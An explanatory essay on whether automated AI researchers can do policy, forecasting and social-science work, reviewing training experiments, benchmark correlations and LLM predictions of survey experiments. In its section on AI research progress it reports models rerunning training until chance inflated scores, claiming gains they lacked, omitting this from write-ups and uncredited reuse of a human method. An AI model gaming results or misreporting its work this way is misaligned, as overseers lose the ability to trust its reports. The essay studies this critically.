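# Are automated AI researchers likely to be competent at policy and social questions?

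## What the question asks and how policy work differs from coding

An automated AI researcher is an AI system that carries out all or most of a research project without a person directing each step. AI companies are building such systems mainly to do AI research, which includes writing code, running experiments on models, and finding better ways to train them. OpenAI said on 6 September 2026 that it had reached an earlier stage, a "research intern". According to eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here*, this means a system that completes well-defined research tasks under human direction. OpenAI's target date for a full automated researcher is March 2028.

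Much of what governments need to know about AI lies outside AI research, in social science, policy analysis and forecasting, and being good at coding does not guarantee being good at these. If AI research speeds up, the people who govern AI will need answers to policy questions sooner, and human analysts are few and slow. Automated researchers could do much of this work, but if they are not good at it, they could overwhelm officials with plausible but wrong advice.

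### How developers train and test these systems

Each of these systems is built around a language model, a program that has learned from a huge body of text to produce more text. An agent is a language model that works towards a goal over many steps, using tools such as code and web search. The scaffold is the program around the model. It organises the model's searches and sub-questions, runs the commands the model writes and assembles the final answer. Testing an agent therefore tests the model and scaffold together, and either can cause a bad result.

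After a model has learned from text, developers improve it by reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task many times, each attempt gets a score, and training makes the model more likely to behave in the ways that scored well. The source of the score matters a great deal. A verifiable reward comes from an automatic check, such as whether code passes its unit tests (small programs that check whether it gives the right output) or whether an answer equals a known number. These checks cost very little, so developers can run huge numbers of them.

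No unit test can check an essay on whether a city should charge drivers for entering the centre. For answers like that, developers ask people which of two responses they prefer, train a second model, called a reward model, to predict those preferences, and use its score in place of a test result. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) traces the use of this technique in language models back to 2019. The technique trains a model to write what people approve of. That overlaps with what is true, but a well-organised memo with a wrong estimate may please its readers just as much as a correct one.

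Testing has the same problem. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. RLHF Book's *The Evolution of Frontier Model Evaluation* describes a common procedure in which a program extracts the model's final answer and checks whether it exactly matches the key. Benchmarks often also report the chance that at least one of several attempts is right. That figure is useful in programming, where a system can make a hundred attempts and keep the one that passes, but less useful in policy, where someone would still have to choose among a hundred memos.

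A model can also score high because of contamination, which means that the test's answers appear in its training data or search results. Contamination is especially likely with social questions because the web has many accounts of how past elections and famous experiments turned out.

### How far agents have come in AI research

Coding agents matured first, partly because companies prioritized them. *Slow takeoff for AI R&D, fast takeoff for everything else* (2025) argued that because the AI industry was small and had focused on automating engineering, it had produced almost no competent agents of any other kind. By May 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had scored 93.9% on SWE-Bench, a test of software engineering, and Import AI's *Automating AI Research* (2026) treated the benchmark as effectively saturated.

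Progress on well-defined research tasks has continued since. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) reports a pilot in which participants tried to speed up a training script, each using one of two randomly assigned Anthropic models. People with the newer model, Fable 5, took about 4.4 hours to get as far as people with Opus 4.6 got in eight. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) adds that these abilities are becoming harder to measure.

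Inventing something is harder to score than speeding up a script, which can be timed. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes how the research group Epoch AI tested whether models could match a recent human invention, a training technique in which a model learns from its own previous mistakes. Epoch chose two models that had never seen the paper on that technique, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Fable 5. Each had 3,000 hours of processor time, without internet access, to invent a training technique that would beat a strong existing baseline. Epoch then measured what share of the human technique's gain each model achieved.

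On a generous reading, Sol's method reached 35%. But it also made training much slower, and the figure fell to 15% when Epoch compared scores at similar running times. Fable 5's method brought no improvement, although the model claimed one. Both models also repeated nearly identical training runs until chance produced a better score, and their transcripts show they recognised that this would inflate the result. Fable 5's write-up mentioned the reruns only in passing and Sol's left them out, so Epoch's staff had to check everything by hand.

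Newer models did better, but contamination helps explain the improvement. GPT-6 Astra, which got the highest score, searched the starting code for the abbreviation of the human technique, partially reconstructed that technique, and derived its own method from the reconstruction. Its write-up did not credit the original. Owen and Bye conclude that memory accounts for most of the score. Astra still did not match the original paper, which suggests that it also had difficulty carrying out a known idea.

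Epoch's test still produced a number, but *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) relied on expert review instead. The researchers found two teams with unpublished papers, gave an agent the central question of each paper, and asked the teams to grade the agent's work as they would a conference submission. One question was about controlling the personas that language models adopt. The other asked for a way to detect when a model for tabular data is given data unlike what it was built for. The agent, Claude Opus 4.8 in a general-purpose scaffold, had six days, $3,000 of credit for running the model, and processors for experiments.

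It handled all the engineering, including running hundreds of experiments and repairing machines that crashed. Nine of the eleven collaborators who answered a survey beforehand had expected it to get stuck in a loop of errors. The authors still rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6.

The agents' problems were mostly with judgment. They started from hypotheses that resembled the authors' early ideas, tested them on small or artificial datasets, and abandoned them after one weak result. In one project, the agent planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. Viet Nguyen, who graded the tabular-data paper, called it "a huge leap" to claim from a few failed attempts that no usable signal exists. AI reviewers raised many of the same criticisms during the work, and the agents responded by adding caveats.

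Two papers are a small sample, and the graders knew that an AI had written what they were reading. Kapoor and Narayanan (2026), in *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, also acknowledge that they had already taken a public position in the debate about self-improving AI. Still, a repeat of one project with GPT-5.6 Sol in a different scaffold produced nearly all the same failures, so a bad scaffold probably didn't cause them. Stronger models have come out since and may well do better. But Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models, including the two in the title, on real, ordinary office tasks from Epoch and found that none yet met the standard Epoch sets for employees.

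### Four kinds of policy and social question

"AI research" covers many activities. Epoch AI lists more than sixty, each rated from 0 to 5 for how far current systems automate it. Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* assumes that many of these activities are ultimately programming. Policy work is just as varied but involves much less programming. It divides roughly into four tasks, all of which can be illustrated by a proposal to raise the minimum wage.

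Forecasting an event means giving the probability that it will happen by a certain date, such as the probability that parliament will raise the minimum wage before the end of next year.

Predicting what an intervention will do means estimating the difference it makes, such as how many fewer hours of work restaurants will offer if the minimum wage goes up by 10% than if it doesn't. This is harder to check than a forecast, because nobody can observe the same restaurants in the same year without the increase.

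Analysing social data starts from records that already exist. For example, an analyst might use payroll records from two neighbouring regions with similar economies to study what happened to employment after one of them raised its minimum wage.

Policy advice draws on all of this and also requires weighing the results. For example, an adviser may have to recommend whether the government should raise the minimum wage, and by how much, if some workers will earn more and others will lose their jobs.

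### What can show that an answer is wrong

In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith sorts research by how people tell good work from bad. He focuses on alignment research, the effort to make AI systems behave as people intend, but his categories apply to any field.

In what Carlsmith calls "number go up" domains, researchers can judge work by a precise metric, such as whether a model predicts internet text better than its predecessor. Normal science, such as biology or physics, has no single metric, and scientists argue about whether an experiment was worth running and what it means. But further experiments keep correcting them, and experts can check the proof where the work is mathematical. Conceptual research, which for Carlsmith includes philosophy, futurism and some kinds of political debate, has no experiments or proofs to settle disagreements. People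 think, argue and reach a view, with no further check on whether they are right.

Carlsmith classes research as conceptual based on how it can be checked, not how deep the thinking is. He does not include relativity, which was an enormous conceptual advance, because physicists could test its predictions. Futurism is conceptual even though its questions have right answers, because those answers arrive too late for anyone who has to judge the work now.

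Good evaluation matters for automation because developers can train a model directly on the evaluation signal. Even if they don't, they can try changes to the system and keep the ones that improve its work. Where evaluation is weak, Carlsmith expects that the AI may instead play to the evaluator's biases, cheat on whatever check exists, or produce work that the evaluator doesn't know how to judge.

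The four tasks do not fit neatly into Carlsmith's categories. Short-range forecasting comes close to "number go up", because thousands of questions resolve every month and a developer can score a model's probabilities against the outcomes, or test the model on events that happened after its training data ends. A forecast of what AI will have done to employment by 2045 is futurism, and conceptual in Carlsmith's sense, because it can't be scored before governments have to act.

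Predicting an intervention's effects is normal science when someone can run the experiment. A labour ministry can randomly assign job seekers to one of two training courses and compare their wages a year later, but it can't randomly assign a country to one of two minimum wages. Carlsmith notes that economists often cannot run controlled experiments and have to fit curves to existing data. The less a proposed policy resembles anything governments have tried, the more predictions about it depend on argument.

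Most of the work in analysing social data is coding, but an automatic check that the program runs and reproduces a published number cannot confirm that the analyst measured the right thing. Alizadeh, Margetts and colleagues, in *Toward Responsible AI Scientists for Social Science*, give the example of socioeconomic status, which one researcher measures by individual income, another by family income, and a third by a combination of income, wealth, education and occupation. Each choice depends on a theory of what status is. They argue that social science has no real counterpart to an accuracy score, so evaluators have to look at several kinds of validity instead. Social science is still normal science, but it has weaker ways of correcting errors than physics does.

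The same paper also raises a concern about undisclosed search, where an agent tries many versions of an analysis and reports the one that came out well. Epoch's two models did much the same with their training runs. A machine-learning researcher who suspects this can rerun the training and get fresh results, but a social scientist with thirty years of records for one country has no second thirty years to test the result on.

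Advice is the most conceptual of the four tasks, because part of the disagreement is over values. Alizadeh and colleagues mention tools that predict whether a defendant will reoffend. One standard of fairness requires a "high risk" label to be right equally often for every group, while another requires the tool to make mistakes at the same rate in every group. The choice between them depends on whose harm counts and how much, so more data on reoffending won't settle it.

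None of this proves that automated researchers will be bad at policy. Carlsmith finds current models decent at philosophy, better than most smart undergraduates, and notes that conceptual work has the practical advantage of not requiring anyone to wait for experiments to finish. He also thinks automated experiments could improve people's methods for judging such work. Developers may not even need a good way to score policy answers if training on tasks with precise metrics builds general abilities that carry over to policy. Carlsmith thinks this is possible but might require considerably more powerful, and more dangerous, systems.

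## Training experiments and benchmark correlations: does skill at code carry over?

Carlsmith thinks skill at code and maths could carry over to policy work, which is partly an empirical question. If it doesn't, someone will have to train models for policy work separately, with much worse reward signals. Some researchers train copies of one model in different ways and compare what each copy gets better at. Others use the published scores of many models to check whether those that are good at code are good at everything else.

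### Why skills might carry over, and why they might not

A coding agent and a policy adviser can be the same model with different instructions. Its pretraining text includes economics textbooks, court judgments and parliamentary debates as well as code, so it learns what inflation is before reinforcement learning on code begins. That later training may only need to teach it to apply this knowledge more carefully, by splitting a problem into parts, keeping track of assumptions and going back when two results contradict each other. Those habits would help with a tax reform as well as with a broken program. Some policy work is itself programming, such as cleaning the payroll records in the minimum-wage example.

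*The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (2026) collects arguments for and against LLMs being good at business strategy, which resembles policy in that people have to choose before anyone can know the right answer. The optimistic argument is that a model can process far more information than a manager and judges more consistently.

One reason for doubt is that much of what a good strategist knows is learned through practice and rarely written down, so it is mostly missing from training text. An experienced official may know which agency will quietly ignore a new rule, even if nobody has written it down. Strategists also face Knightian uncertainty, in which nobody can assign probabilities to the outcomes. Some scholars of strategy argue that the decisive step in such cases is to come up with a new theory of the situation that shows which facts matter. They think a model trained on existing text can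 recombine old ideas but can't originate such a theory.

Slow feedback adds to the problem. A programmer finds out within seconds whether a program runs, but a minister who raises the school-leaving age may wait twenty years to see the effect on wages, and by then other changes in the economy will have affected wages too. Developers can't let a model practise such decisions millions of times, and the habits it picks up from code may not suit policy work. Trying variations until one passes is a sensible way to fix a program, but in data analysis it becomes the undisclosed search that worries Alizadeh and colleagues.

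### Changing the prompts and the reward one at a time

A model trained on maths usually differs from one trained on conversation in both the prompts it saw and what scored its answers. Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026) varied the two separately in *Where and What to Reward?*. They started with Qwen3-4B-Base, a small open model that had learned from text but had not yet gone through reinforcement learning. They trained copies of it with the same algorithm on 5,000 prompts each, which took about three hours per copy on one machine.

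The prompts came from three pools: competition maths problems; questions from many subjects, mostly science and engineering, with some from business, economics and history; and open-ended requests of the kind people type into a chatbot. For the maths and mixed-subject prompts, the reward came from either a verifier, which automatically checked the final answer, or a reward model that did not see the correct answer. For the chat prompts, it could come only from the reward model.

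Yin and colleagues then tested every copy on maths, code and chat. The chat test, AlpacaEval 2, reports how often an LLM judge (a language model that grades other texts) prefers the model's answer to a fixed rival's, with a correction for length. These were the main results, in per cent:

| Training prompts | Reward | MATH500 (maths) | HumanEval (code) | AlpacaEval 2 (chat) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
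| None (base model) | None | 71.6 | 58.5 | 4.3 |
| Maths | Verifier | 79.8 | 82.9 | 29.9 |
| Maths | Reward model | 78.8 | 81.1 | 34.3 |
| Mixed subjects | Verifier | 77.6 | 84.2 | 35.1 |
| Mixed subjects | Reward model | 78.6 | 78.0 | 47.8 |
| Chat | Reward model | 79.2 | 82.3 | 61.2 |

The trained copies barely differ on maths and code. The copy trained on chat, which never saw a correct answer, did about as well on MATH500 as the copy trained on maths with a verifier. Maths training also raised the HumanEval score by 24 points, although its prompts contained almost no programming. Skills therefore carried over from one checkable subject to another, and from open-ended chat to both. The researchers suggest that a good reward model may have partly learned to recognise correct reasoning. On the hardest competition problems, maths training with a verifier still scored slightly higher (14.3%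 against 11.7%).

Maths training improved chat performance a lot, but much less than chat training did. Training on maths with a verifier raised the AlpacaEval 2 score from 4.3 to 29.9, while training on chat with a reward model reached 61.2. Some of the gain from maths training probably comes from the base model learning to answer requests at all, since until then it had only learned to continue text.

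Both the prompts and the reward contributed to the gap. On maths prompts, replacing the verifier with the reward model added only 4 points, perhaps because correct answers to a competition problem differ little in quality. On mixed-subject prompts, the same change added 13. Even with 46 times as many mixed-subject prompts, a model from *General-Reasoner* (2025) trained with a verifier scored only 30.3.

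A policy memo looks more like an answer to a chat prompt than like a maths solution, so this result is some evidence, though weak, that practice at code and maths will leave policy skill well behind. It is weak because AlpacaEval 2 is a poor proxy for policy work. The chat-trained copy was trained to score well on a model of human preferences, and another language model then judged its answers against those of a competitor. Part of its lead may therefore come from a pleasing style rather than better content.

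Yin and colleagues checked for the obvious forms of this. The lead remained on a second chat benchmark after a correction for length and formatting (77.0 against 62.8). A different judge, Gemini 3.8 Flash, gave much lower scores on AlpacaEval 2, but the order was the same (21.9 against 8.9). Neither check shows whether the preferred answers were more often true.

The pattern also held on a model twice the size, where maths training with a verifier led to a score of 35.6 and chat training to 63.6. Both models are far smaller than the ones companies use as researchers, and the experiment limited them to a single reply, without extended reasoning or tools. The ability to plan and carry out the many steps of a policy project may carry over from coding much better than the ability to write a good reply, but a chatbot test can't detect that.

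Companies can also use both kinds of training. When Yin and colleagues trained the smaller model on maths with a verifier and then on chat with the reward model, it scored 83.2 on MATH500, the best of any run on that model, and 48.8 on AlpacaEval 2. Commercial developers often combine the two as well, so the score of 29.9 is not a forecast of how their models will do.

The experiment is better evidence about which skills benefit from more training. Going from 1,000 chat prompts to 5,000 raised the AlpacaEval 2 score from 34.8 to 61.2 with no sign of levelling off, although the larger runs also trained for longer. In maths and code, 1,000 prompts were enough to produce most of the gain. If policy writing resembles chat in this respect, it will keep improving with more training on policy writing itself.

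### Training on economics, psychology and history

Several groups have tried to build rewards for subjects beyond maths and code. *General-Reasoner* collected about 230,000 questions with short, checkable answers across many subjects, and trained a small model to recognise a correct answer even when it is written differently from the reference answer. The approach typically raised scores by about 10% on broad exams such as MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test whose subjects include economics, psychology, history and law.

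*RLPR* (Yu, Ji and colleagues, 2025) uses no separate verifier. Its reward is the probability the model gives to the reference answer after reasoning, minus the probability it gives without reasoning. The 77,000 training questions included no maths.

Yu and colleagues' results suggest that training on a wider range of subjects added little to training on maths alone. On MMLU-Pro, the base model scored 45.3. SimpleRL-Zoo, which trained the same base model only on maths, reached 54.1, while General-Reasoner reached 55.4 and Yu and colleagues' own model reached 56.0. Maths training alone therefore produced 8.8 points of the best model's 10.7-point gain, or about four-fifths. The test used a sample of 1,000 questions, so differences of a point or two between the trained models could be due to chance.

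That is fairly strong evidence that the skill carries over to exams. But three models that started from a version of the base model already specialised for maths scored between 39.5 and 46.9, so heavy specialisation may weaken other knowledge. Exams also cover only the part of economics that has an answer key, which includes finding the equilibrium price from two equations but not deciding whether a particular city should cap its rents.

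In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) tried using a checklist to reward these more open-ended answers. For each prompt, a strong language model reads a reference answer and writes 7 to 20 criteria, each labelled essential, important, optional or a pitfall to avoid. An LLM judge then decides which criteria a response meets. In one version, the reward is the total weight of the criteria met divided by the total weight of all the criteria.

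Suppose a rubric for a memo on rent control had three items: an essential one (weight 1.0) for estimating the effect on new building, an important one (0.7) for identifying which tenants gain, and a pitfall (0.9) for not treating one city's experience as proof. A memo that met the first two but not the third would score 1.7 out of 2.6, or 0.65.

Gunjal and colleagues tested their method only in medicine and science. On part of HealthBench, a set of clinical conversations with physician-written checklists, a model trained on a judge's overall impression scored 23.9%. The best rubric version, in which the judge reads the rubric and then gives a single mark, scored 35.9%. Much of the improvement came from the reference answers. A model scored 31.7% when trained with a judge that had a reference answer but no rubric, and 32.0% when trained with rubrics written without a reference.

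A rubric works best when someone already knows what a good answer contains. Doctors can mostly agree on how to handle chest pain, but economists who disagree about rent control would write different rubrics, and training on one would teach the model the views of whoever wrote it.

*Psyche-R1* (2025) reports only limited earlier research on reasoning in psychological models. It combines reasoning with professional knowledge and empathy, which suits counselling better than predicting how people will respond to a new law. Researchers have also trained models directly on the results of past social experiments, which at least provide real outcomes to check against.

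### Why one model tends to lead on every benchmark

Controlled experiments use small models because training the largest ones many times would cost too much. Published benchmark scores cover the largest models too, and a model that does well on one benchmark usually does well on the others. Epoch AI compared how pairs of benchmarks rank the same models and found a median correlation of 0.73, where 1 would mean identical rankings and 0 no relationship. The median was 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category, such as two maths tests, and 0.68 for benchmarks in different categories.

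Psychologists noticed the same regularity in people's test scores more than a century ago and developed factor analysis to find a few hidden dimensions that would account for the correlations among many tests. When a single dimension accounts for most of the differences between models, researchers call it a general factor. Principal component analysis, a related method, finds the weighted sum of the scores that captures as much of the variation between models as possible, then a second sum that captures as much as possible of what remains, and so on. Each of these sums is called a component, and its eigenvalue measures how much variation it captures.

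In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, Krakauer (2026) applied this method to 19 models and five benchmarks: MMLU (exam questions in many subjects), GSM8K (school maths), MATH (competition maths), HumanEval (programming) and GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science). The method first rescales each benchmark to contribute one unit of variation, for a total of five. If the benchmarks were unrelated, all five eigenvalues would be 1, whereas if they gave the models exactly the same relative scores, one eigenvalue would be 5 and the other four would be 0.

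The actual eigenvalues were 4.50, 0.35, 0.10, 0.05 and 0.03. The first component captures 4.50 of the 5 units, or 90% of the variation. When people take a set of mental tests, the first component typically captures 40% to 60%.

The same eigenvalues also give an effective dimensionality, which estimates how many separate abilities the tests measure. The formula squares the sum of the eigenvalues and divides it by the sum of their squares:

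(4.50 + 0.35 + 0.10 + 0.05 + 0.03)² ÷ (4.50² + 0.35² + 0.10² + 0.05² + 0.03²) = 25.30 ÷ 20.39 ≈ 1.2

These five benchmarks are so strongly correlated that together they provide little more information than a single one would.

Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026), in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, found the same structure in a much larger sample of 156 models and ten benchmarks. One factor accounted for 75% of the variation, and every benchmark was strongly related to it. They consider this a weakness of current testing because it means many benchmarks measure the same thing.

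Krakauer also reports that the general factor weakened after companies released reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. On four benchmarks (the same five without GPQA Diamond), the first component explained 92% of the variation among eight models from March 2023 to March 2024, but 64% among models released from September 2024 on. If models are becoming specialists, skill at code will become a weaker predictor of their other abilities.

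But the later group has only four models, which Krakauer acknowledges is too few to confirm a second factor. Correlations also tend to be weaker among models of similar ability, because small quirks make up more of the difference between them. When Krakauer analysed the new and older models together, the first component stayed above 90%.

### What a general factor can and cannot show

Coding and policy scores could correlate strongly across models even if the two skills were unrelated. If companies separately improved both skills every year, a model from 2025 would beat a model from 2021 at both. Epoch AI warns that its own correlations have this problem, since one of its benchmarks covers models from GPT-2 XL (2019) to Opus 4.5 (2025).

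To measure how much the passage of time contributes, Krakauer used each model's release date to predict its score on each benchmark, then analysed only how far the actual score was above or below that prediction. The first component's share fell from 90% to 77%. General progress over time therefore explains part of the pattern, but most of it remains after adjusting for release date.

Model size may explain much of the rest. In an Oxford master's thesis, *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, Kearns (2025) analysed a public leaderboard and concluded that the dominant factor appears to be a proxy for model size. A statistical model that separately accounted for size fitted the scores better and no longer had a dominant factor. *CogBattery* (2026) gave 54 models a set of cognitive tasks and found that the first component, which captured 39% of the variation, correlated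 at 0.80 with the logarithm of parameter count.

If large models are better at both code and policy because they are large, policy skill should keep improving as companies build larger models, but more training on code wouldn't necessarily improve it. Yin and colleagues compared copies of the same size, so their results can be less encouraging than the benchmark correlations without contradicting them.

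The benchmarks also contain little social science. Among Krakauer's five, only MMLU has any. Epoch sorts its benchmarks into maths, coding, reasoning and "other". Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) lists nine benchmarks that Epoch added in June 2026, whose subjects include forecasting, cybersecurity and research-level physics. A factor common to maths, code and science exams may not extend to subjects that benchmarks rarely include.

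There are hints that skill at code carries over less outside the usual subjects. In Krakauer's data, HumanEval correlates at just 0.04 with MMLU-Pro, which Krakauer takes to mean that programming and difficult general knowledge are nearly independent. That interpretation is probably too strong, because early models mostly lack MMLU-Pro scores, so the comparison covers a narrower range of ability, and because maths training did raise MMLU-Pro scores in Yu and colleagues' comparison.

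*LLM Benchmarking via Representation Multi-task Learning* (2026) finds that most exam subjects cluster tightly around a common ability, but maths and physics do not. A model's score in maths or physics therefore predicts its scores in other subjects less reliably than the high overall correlations suggest. Coding is probably closer to maths than to law or history.

Results on safety tests divide more sharply into separate factors. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) found that a single factor explained only 47% of the variation across eight safety benchmarks and 134 models, and that fitting the data took three factors. Models that were stricter about harmful requests also tended to refuse harmless ones. These tests measure how a model tends to respond more than what it can do, so policy skill need not divide in the same way. But an adviser's usefulness also depends on tendencies,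 such as whether it admits that the evidence is weak.

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* analyses the data behind Epoch's capability index, which combines 39 benchmarks. The first component, general capability, captures only about half of the variation in scores. A second component is borderline significant. Models that score high on it do well at agentic tasks, such as operating a computer, and badly at vision and advanced maths. The five highest-scoring models on this component were all versions of Anthropic's Claude.

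Epoch uses this to compare two explanations of the general factor. In what it calls the "deep" world, a single ability governs performance on all sorts of tasks, so improving it improves them all. In the "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, and developers improve them all because customers want them. Benchmark scores would look much the same in either world. Epoch takes the second component as slight evidence for the contingent world, since Anthropic's work on agentic coding had not made its models exceptional at advanced maths. Those models date from 2024 and 2025, so that gap may well have closed.

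In a contingent world, policy skill would improve only if developers paid for the data and training it needs. Epoch proposes testing for this by finding an unusual benchmark whose answers models can't have seen and checking whether it correlates with the general factor. Haznitrama and colleagues adapted three tests that neuropsychologists use on patients. The combined score correlated at 0.86 with the average of 11 standard benchmarks, but one part, a set of picture puzzles, correlated at only 0.09. They tested only ten models, and none of the tests involves predicting what people will do.

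### Coding scores compared with forecasting and social prediction

The experiment in *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* comes closer. The researchers asked 19 models to predict which of 30 technology projects on Kickstarter, a website where inventors ask the public for funding, would raise the most money. The projects were still collecting money at the time, so the outcomes could not have been in the models' training data. The researchers then checked which benchmark scores correlated with accurate predictions.

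LiveCodeBench, a programming test, accounted for 9% of the differences in accuracy between models, which was not statistically significant. Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions from many fields, accounted for 32%. When the researchers analyzed both together with MMLU-Pro, the estimated effect of coding skill became slightly negative but was again not statistically significant.

These results don't show that coding skill is irrelevant. With only 19 models, the margins of error for the two tests overlap. The accuracy measure is also noisy. When the researchers repeated the exercise with 26 other projects, the models' new ranking had a correlation of only about 0.54 with the old one. Even a perfect measure of a model's foresight could therefore account for only about half of the differences in a single round. Compared with that maximum, 32% is large, and the 9% for coding could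 still reflect a modest real relationship.

The experiment is also relevant to the arguments from tacit knowledge and uncertainty. The best model ranked the projects more accurately than any of three people with business-school training, although its lead over the best of them narrowly missed statistical significance. But Kickstarter is a fairly easy case, because the forecasters all worked from standardised summaries and a crowd of buyers decided the outcome within weeks. The sceptics are thinking of harder cases, such as a new kind of business in an industry that barely exists.

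In *Will Scaling Improve Social Simulation with LLMs?*, Ziems, Held and colleagues (2026) examined social prediction more directly. They had 35 open models predict how groups in different countries answered a values survey, what participants in psychology experiments chose, and how individual Americans answered questions in 2019, given their answers in earlier decades. They compared each model's prediction error with its scores on general benchmarks.

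Coding scores were among the weakest predictors of error. For Canadian survey answers, scores on HumanEval, a coding test, had a correlation of −0.38 with error, compared with −0.78 and −0.73 for two tests of common sense. The correlations are negative because models with higher scores tended to make smaller errors. For the 2019 answers, the correlation was −0.10 for HumanEval, −0.36 for MMLU-Pro and −0.43 for TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions.

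The last set of figures needs some caution because Ziems and colleagues also report that a model's overall benchmark score accounts for 60% of the variation in error on the 2019 answers, which is more than such weak individual correlations should add up to. Even so, coding skill was a poor guide in both their study and the Kickstarter experiment. Someone choosing a model for policy work would probably learn more from its scores on broad, difficult knowledge tests than from a coding leaderboard.

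Even the overall score predicts some social tasks much better than others. It accounted for 60% of the variation in how well models predicted Canadian survey answers but only 6% for Pakistani ones. The researchers link this gap to how often a region's cities appear in the kind of web text that models learn from. General ability made no difference on one psychology experiment, which compared people with and without amnesia.

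All 35 were base models, trained on text without reinforcement learning. Their HumanEval scores therefore reflect how much programming they absorbed from that text, and we can't infer from the weak correlations how months of practice on verifiable coding tasks would affect their social predictions. Ziems and colleagues make no claim about frontier reasoning models or models with search and other tools, the kinds that would do the work of an automated researcher.

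## Predicting the results of social science experiments

Predicting how a policy would change people's survey answers is a different task from predicting the answers themselves. The cleanest way to check predictions about such changes is a randomised experiment, in which researchers divide people at random into a group that receives an intervention and a control group that doesn't. The treatment effect is the difference between the two groups' average outcomes. If a model predicts the size of this effect before it could have had access to the result, anyone can compare the prediction with the result.

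### GPT-4 and seventy survey experiments

In a study published in Nature in July 2026, Ashwini Ashokkumar, Luke Hewitt and colleagues collected 70 survey experiments with 469 treatment effects and 119,330 participants. Every experiment used a nationally representative sample of Americans. The original researchers had preregistered every experiment by recording their plans before collecting data, which gave them less freedom to pick flattering results afterwards.

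Ashokkumar and colleagues described a hypothetical American to GPT-4, showed it the message that one group of participants had read, and asked how that person would answer the survey question. They did this for a representative range of imagined people in each condition and compared the average answers, rather than asking GPT-4 to estimate the treatment effects directly. For example, if imagined people who had read about flood damage rated a carbon tax at 54 out of 100 on average, and those who had read nothing rated it at 50, the predicted treatment effect would be 4 points.

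The predictions were strongly correlated with the real effects. A reanalysis of the data released with the Nature article found a correlation of 0.81 across the 156 comparisons about which the original researchers had stated a hypothesis (Shao, Rezaei and Kamali, 2026, *What Does Matching a Human Intervention Effect Establish?*). The 2024 preprint reported a correlation of 0.85 across 476 effects (Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues, *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*).

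GPT-4's training data might have included some of these experiments. If GPT-4 had relied on memory, it should have done worse on the many experiments that were not yet public when its training data ended, but it did not. The correlation for unpublished studies was 0.90 in the preprint, and the Nature version also found high correlations for studies not posted by the cutoff date. Several models with publicly available weights also did well.

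The researchers also compared GPT-4 with the average of many people's forecasts, which is usually more accurate than a typical individual's forecast because errors in opposite directions cancel out. GPT-4 was about as accurate as this average. Steve Bickley, an economist at Queensland University of Technology, points out that combining the model's predictions with the human ones was more accurate than using either alone, so their errors must partly differ. He also notes that accuracy was in some cases higher for white and Republican samples.

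GPT-4's predictions correlated less strongly with the results in a second archive of 15 megastudies with 606 effects than in the main archive, though about as strongly as pooled expert forecasts did. A megastudy tests many interventions at once, such as twenty different text messages encouraging vaccination. One likely reason for the lower correlations is that interventions with the same goal often have similar effects, which makes them hard to rank. An official choosing between variants of one policy faces the same difficulty and shouldn't expect a correlation of 0.81.

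### Why a high correlation is not enough

GPT-4 estimated effects at about twice their real size. A correlation doesn't show this error, because it measures only whether the predictions rise and fall with the results. Calibration measures whether the predicted sizes match the real ones.

Suppose a health ministry is considering three messages that would raise the vaccination rate by 1, 2 and 3 percentage points. One forecaster predicts double the true effect for each message. Another predicts the average effect correctly but ranks the messages in the wrong order.

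| Message | True effect | Doubled forecast | Reversed forecast |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| B | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| C | 3 | 6 | 1 |
| Correlation with true effects | | 1 | −1 |

The doubled forecast correlates perfectly with the truth and leads the ministry to choose C, the best message, while the reversed forecast leads it to choose A, the worst.

Suppose sending any of the messages to 100,000 people costs £300,000, and the ministry will pay up to £70 for each extra vaccination. The doubled forecast for C implies 6,000 extra vaccinations at £50 each, so the ministry sends C. It gets only 3,000, at £100 each, and should have kept the money. The reversed forecast ranks A first, at £100 per extra vaccination, so the ministry keeps the money, which is the right decision despite the wrong ranking. But if the ministry were willing to pay £120, it would send A and get only 1,000 extra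 vaccinations at £300 each, when C would have been worth sending at £100 each.

Doubling can also lead to the wrong choice between policies if the estimates of their effects come from different sources. If a real trial has shown that home visits raise vaccination by 4 points at the same cost as C, the ministry will wrongly prefer C because its predicted effect is 6 points.

The doubled forecasts correlate perfectly with the true effects but are off by 1, 2 and 3 points, for a total squared error of 14. They are no more accurate than predicting that none of the messages would work, which would also be off by 1, 2 and 3 points.

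GPT-4's real predictions were not much better than this. Shao and colleagues calculated that the predictions reduced the squared error by only 10% compared with always predicting zero. When the researchers scaled down the predictions for each study, using a correction estimated from all the other studies, the reduction rose to 66%. Much of the error was therefore consistent exaggeration, which is easy to correct if someone has already run similar experiments on people.

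Shao and colleagues also counted how often GPT-4's uncorrected predictions were within 0.2 standard deviations of the human results, after allowing for statistical uncertainty. (A standard deviation measures how much people's answers vary, and researchers conventionally call an effect of 0.2 small.) GPT-4 met this standard in 58 of the 156 comparisons. Predicting zero effect every time met it in 72, because many of the real effects were tiny.

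But GPT-4 passed on 16 comparisons where predicting zero failed. A model with equally noisy predictions and no information about which interventions work would be expected to do this on only about 1.6, so GPT-4's predictions clearly contained some of that information. Still, agreement between a model's prediction and an experiment can mean very little if the experiment found almost no effect.

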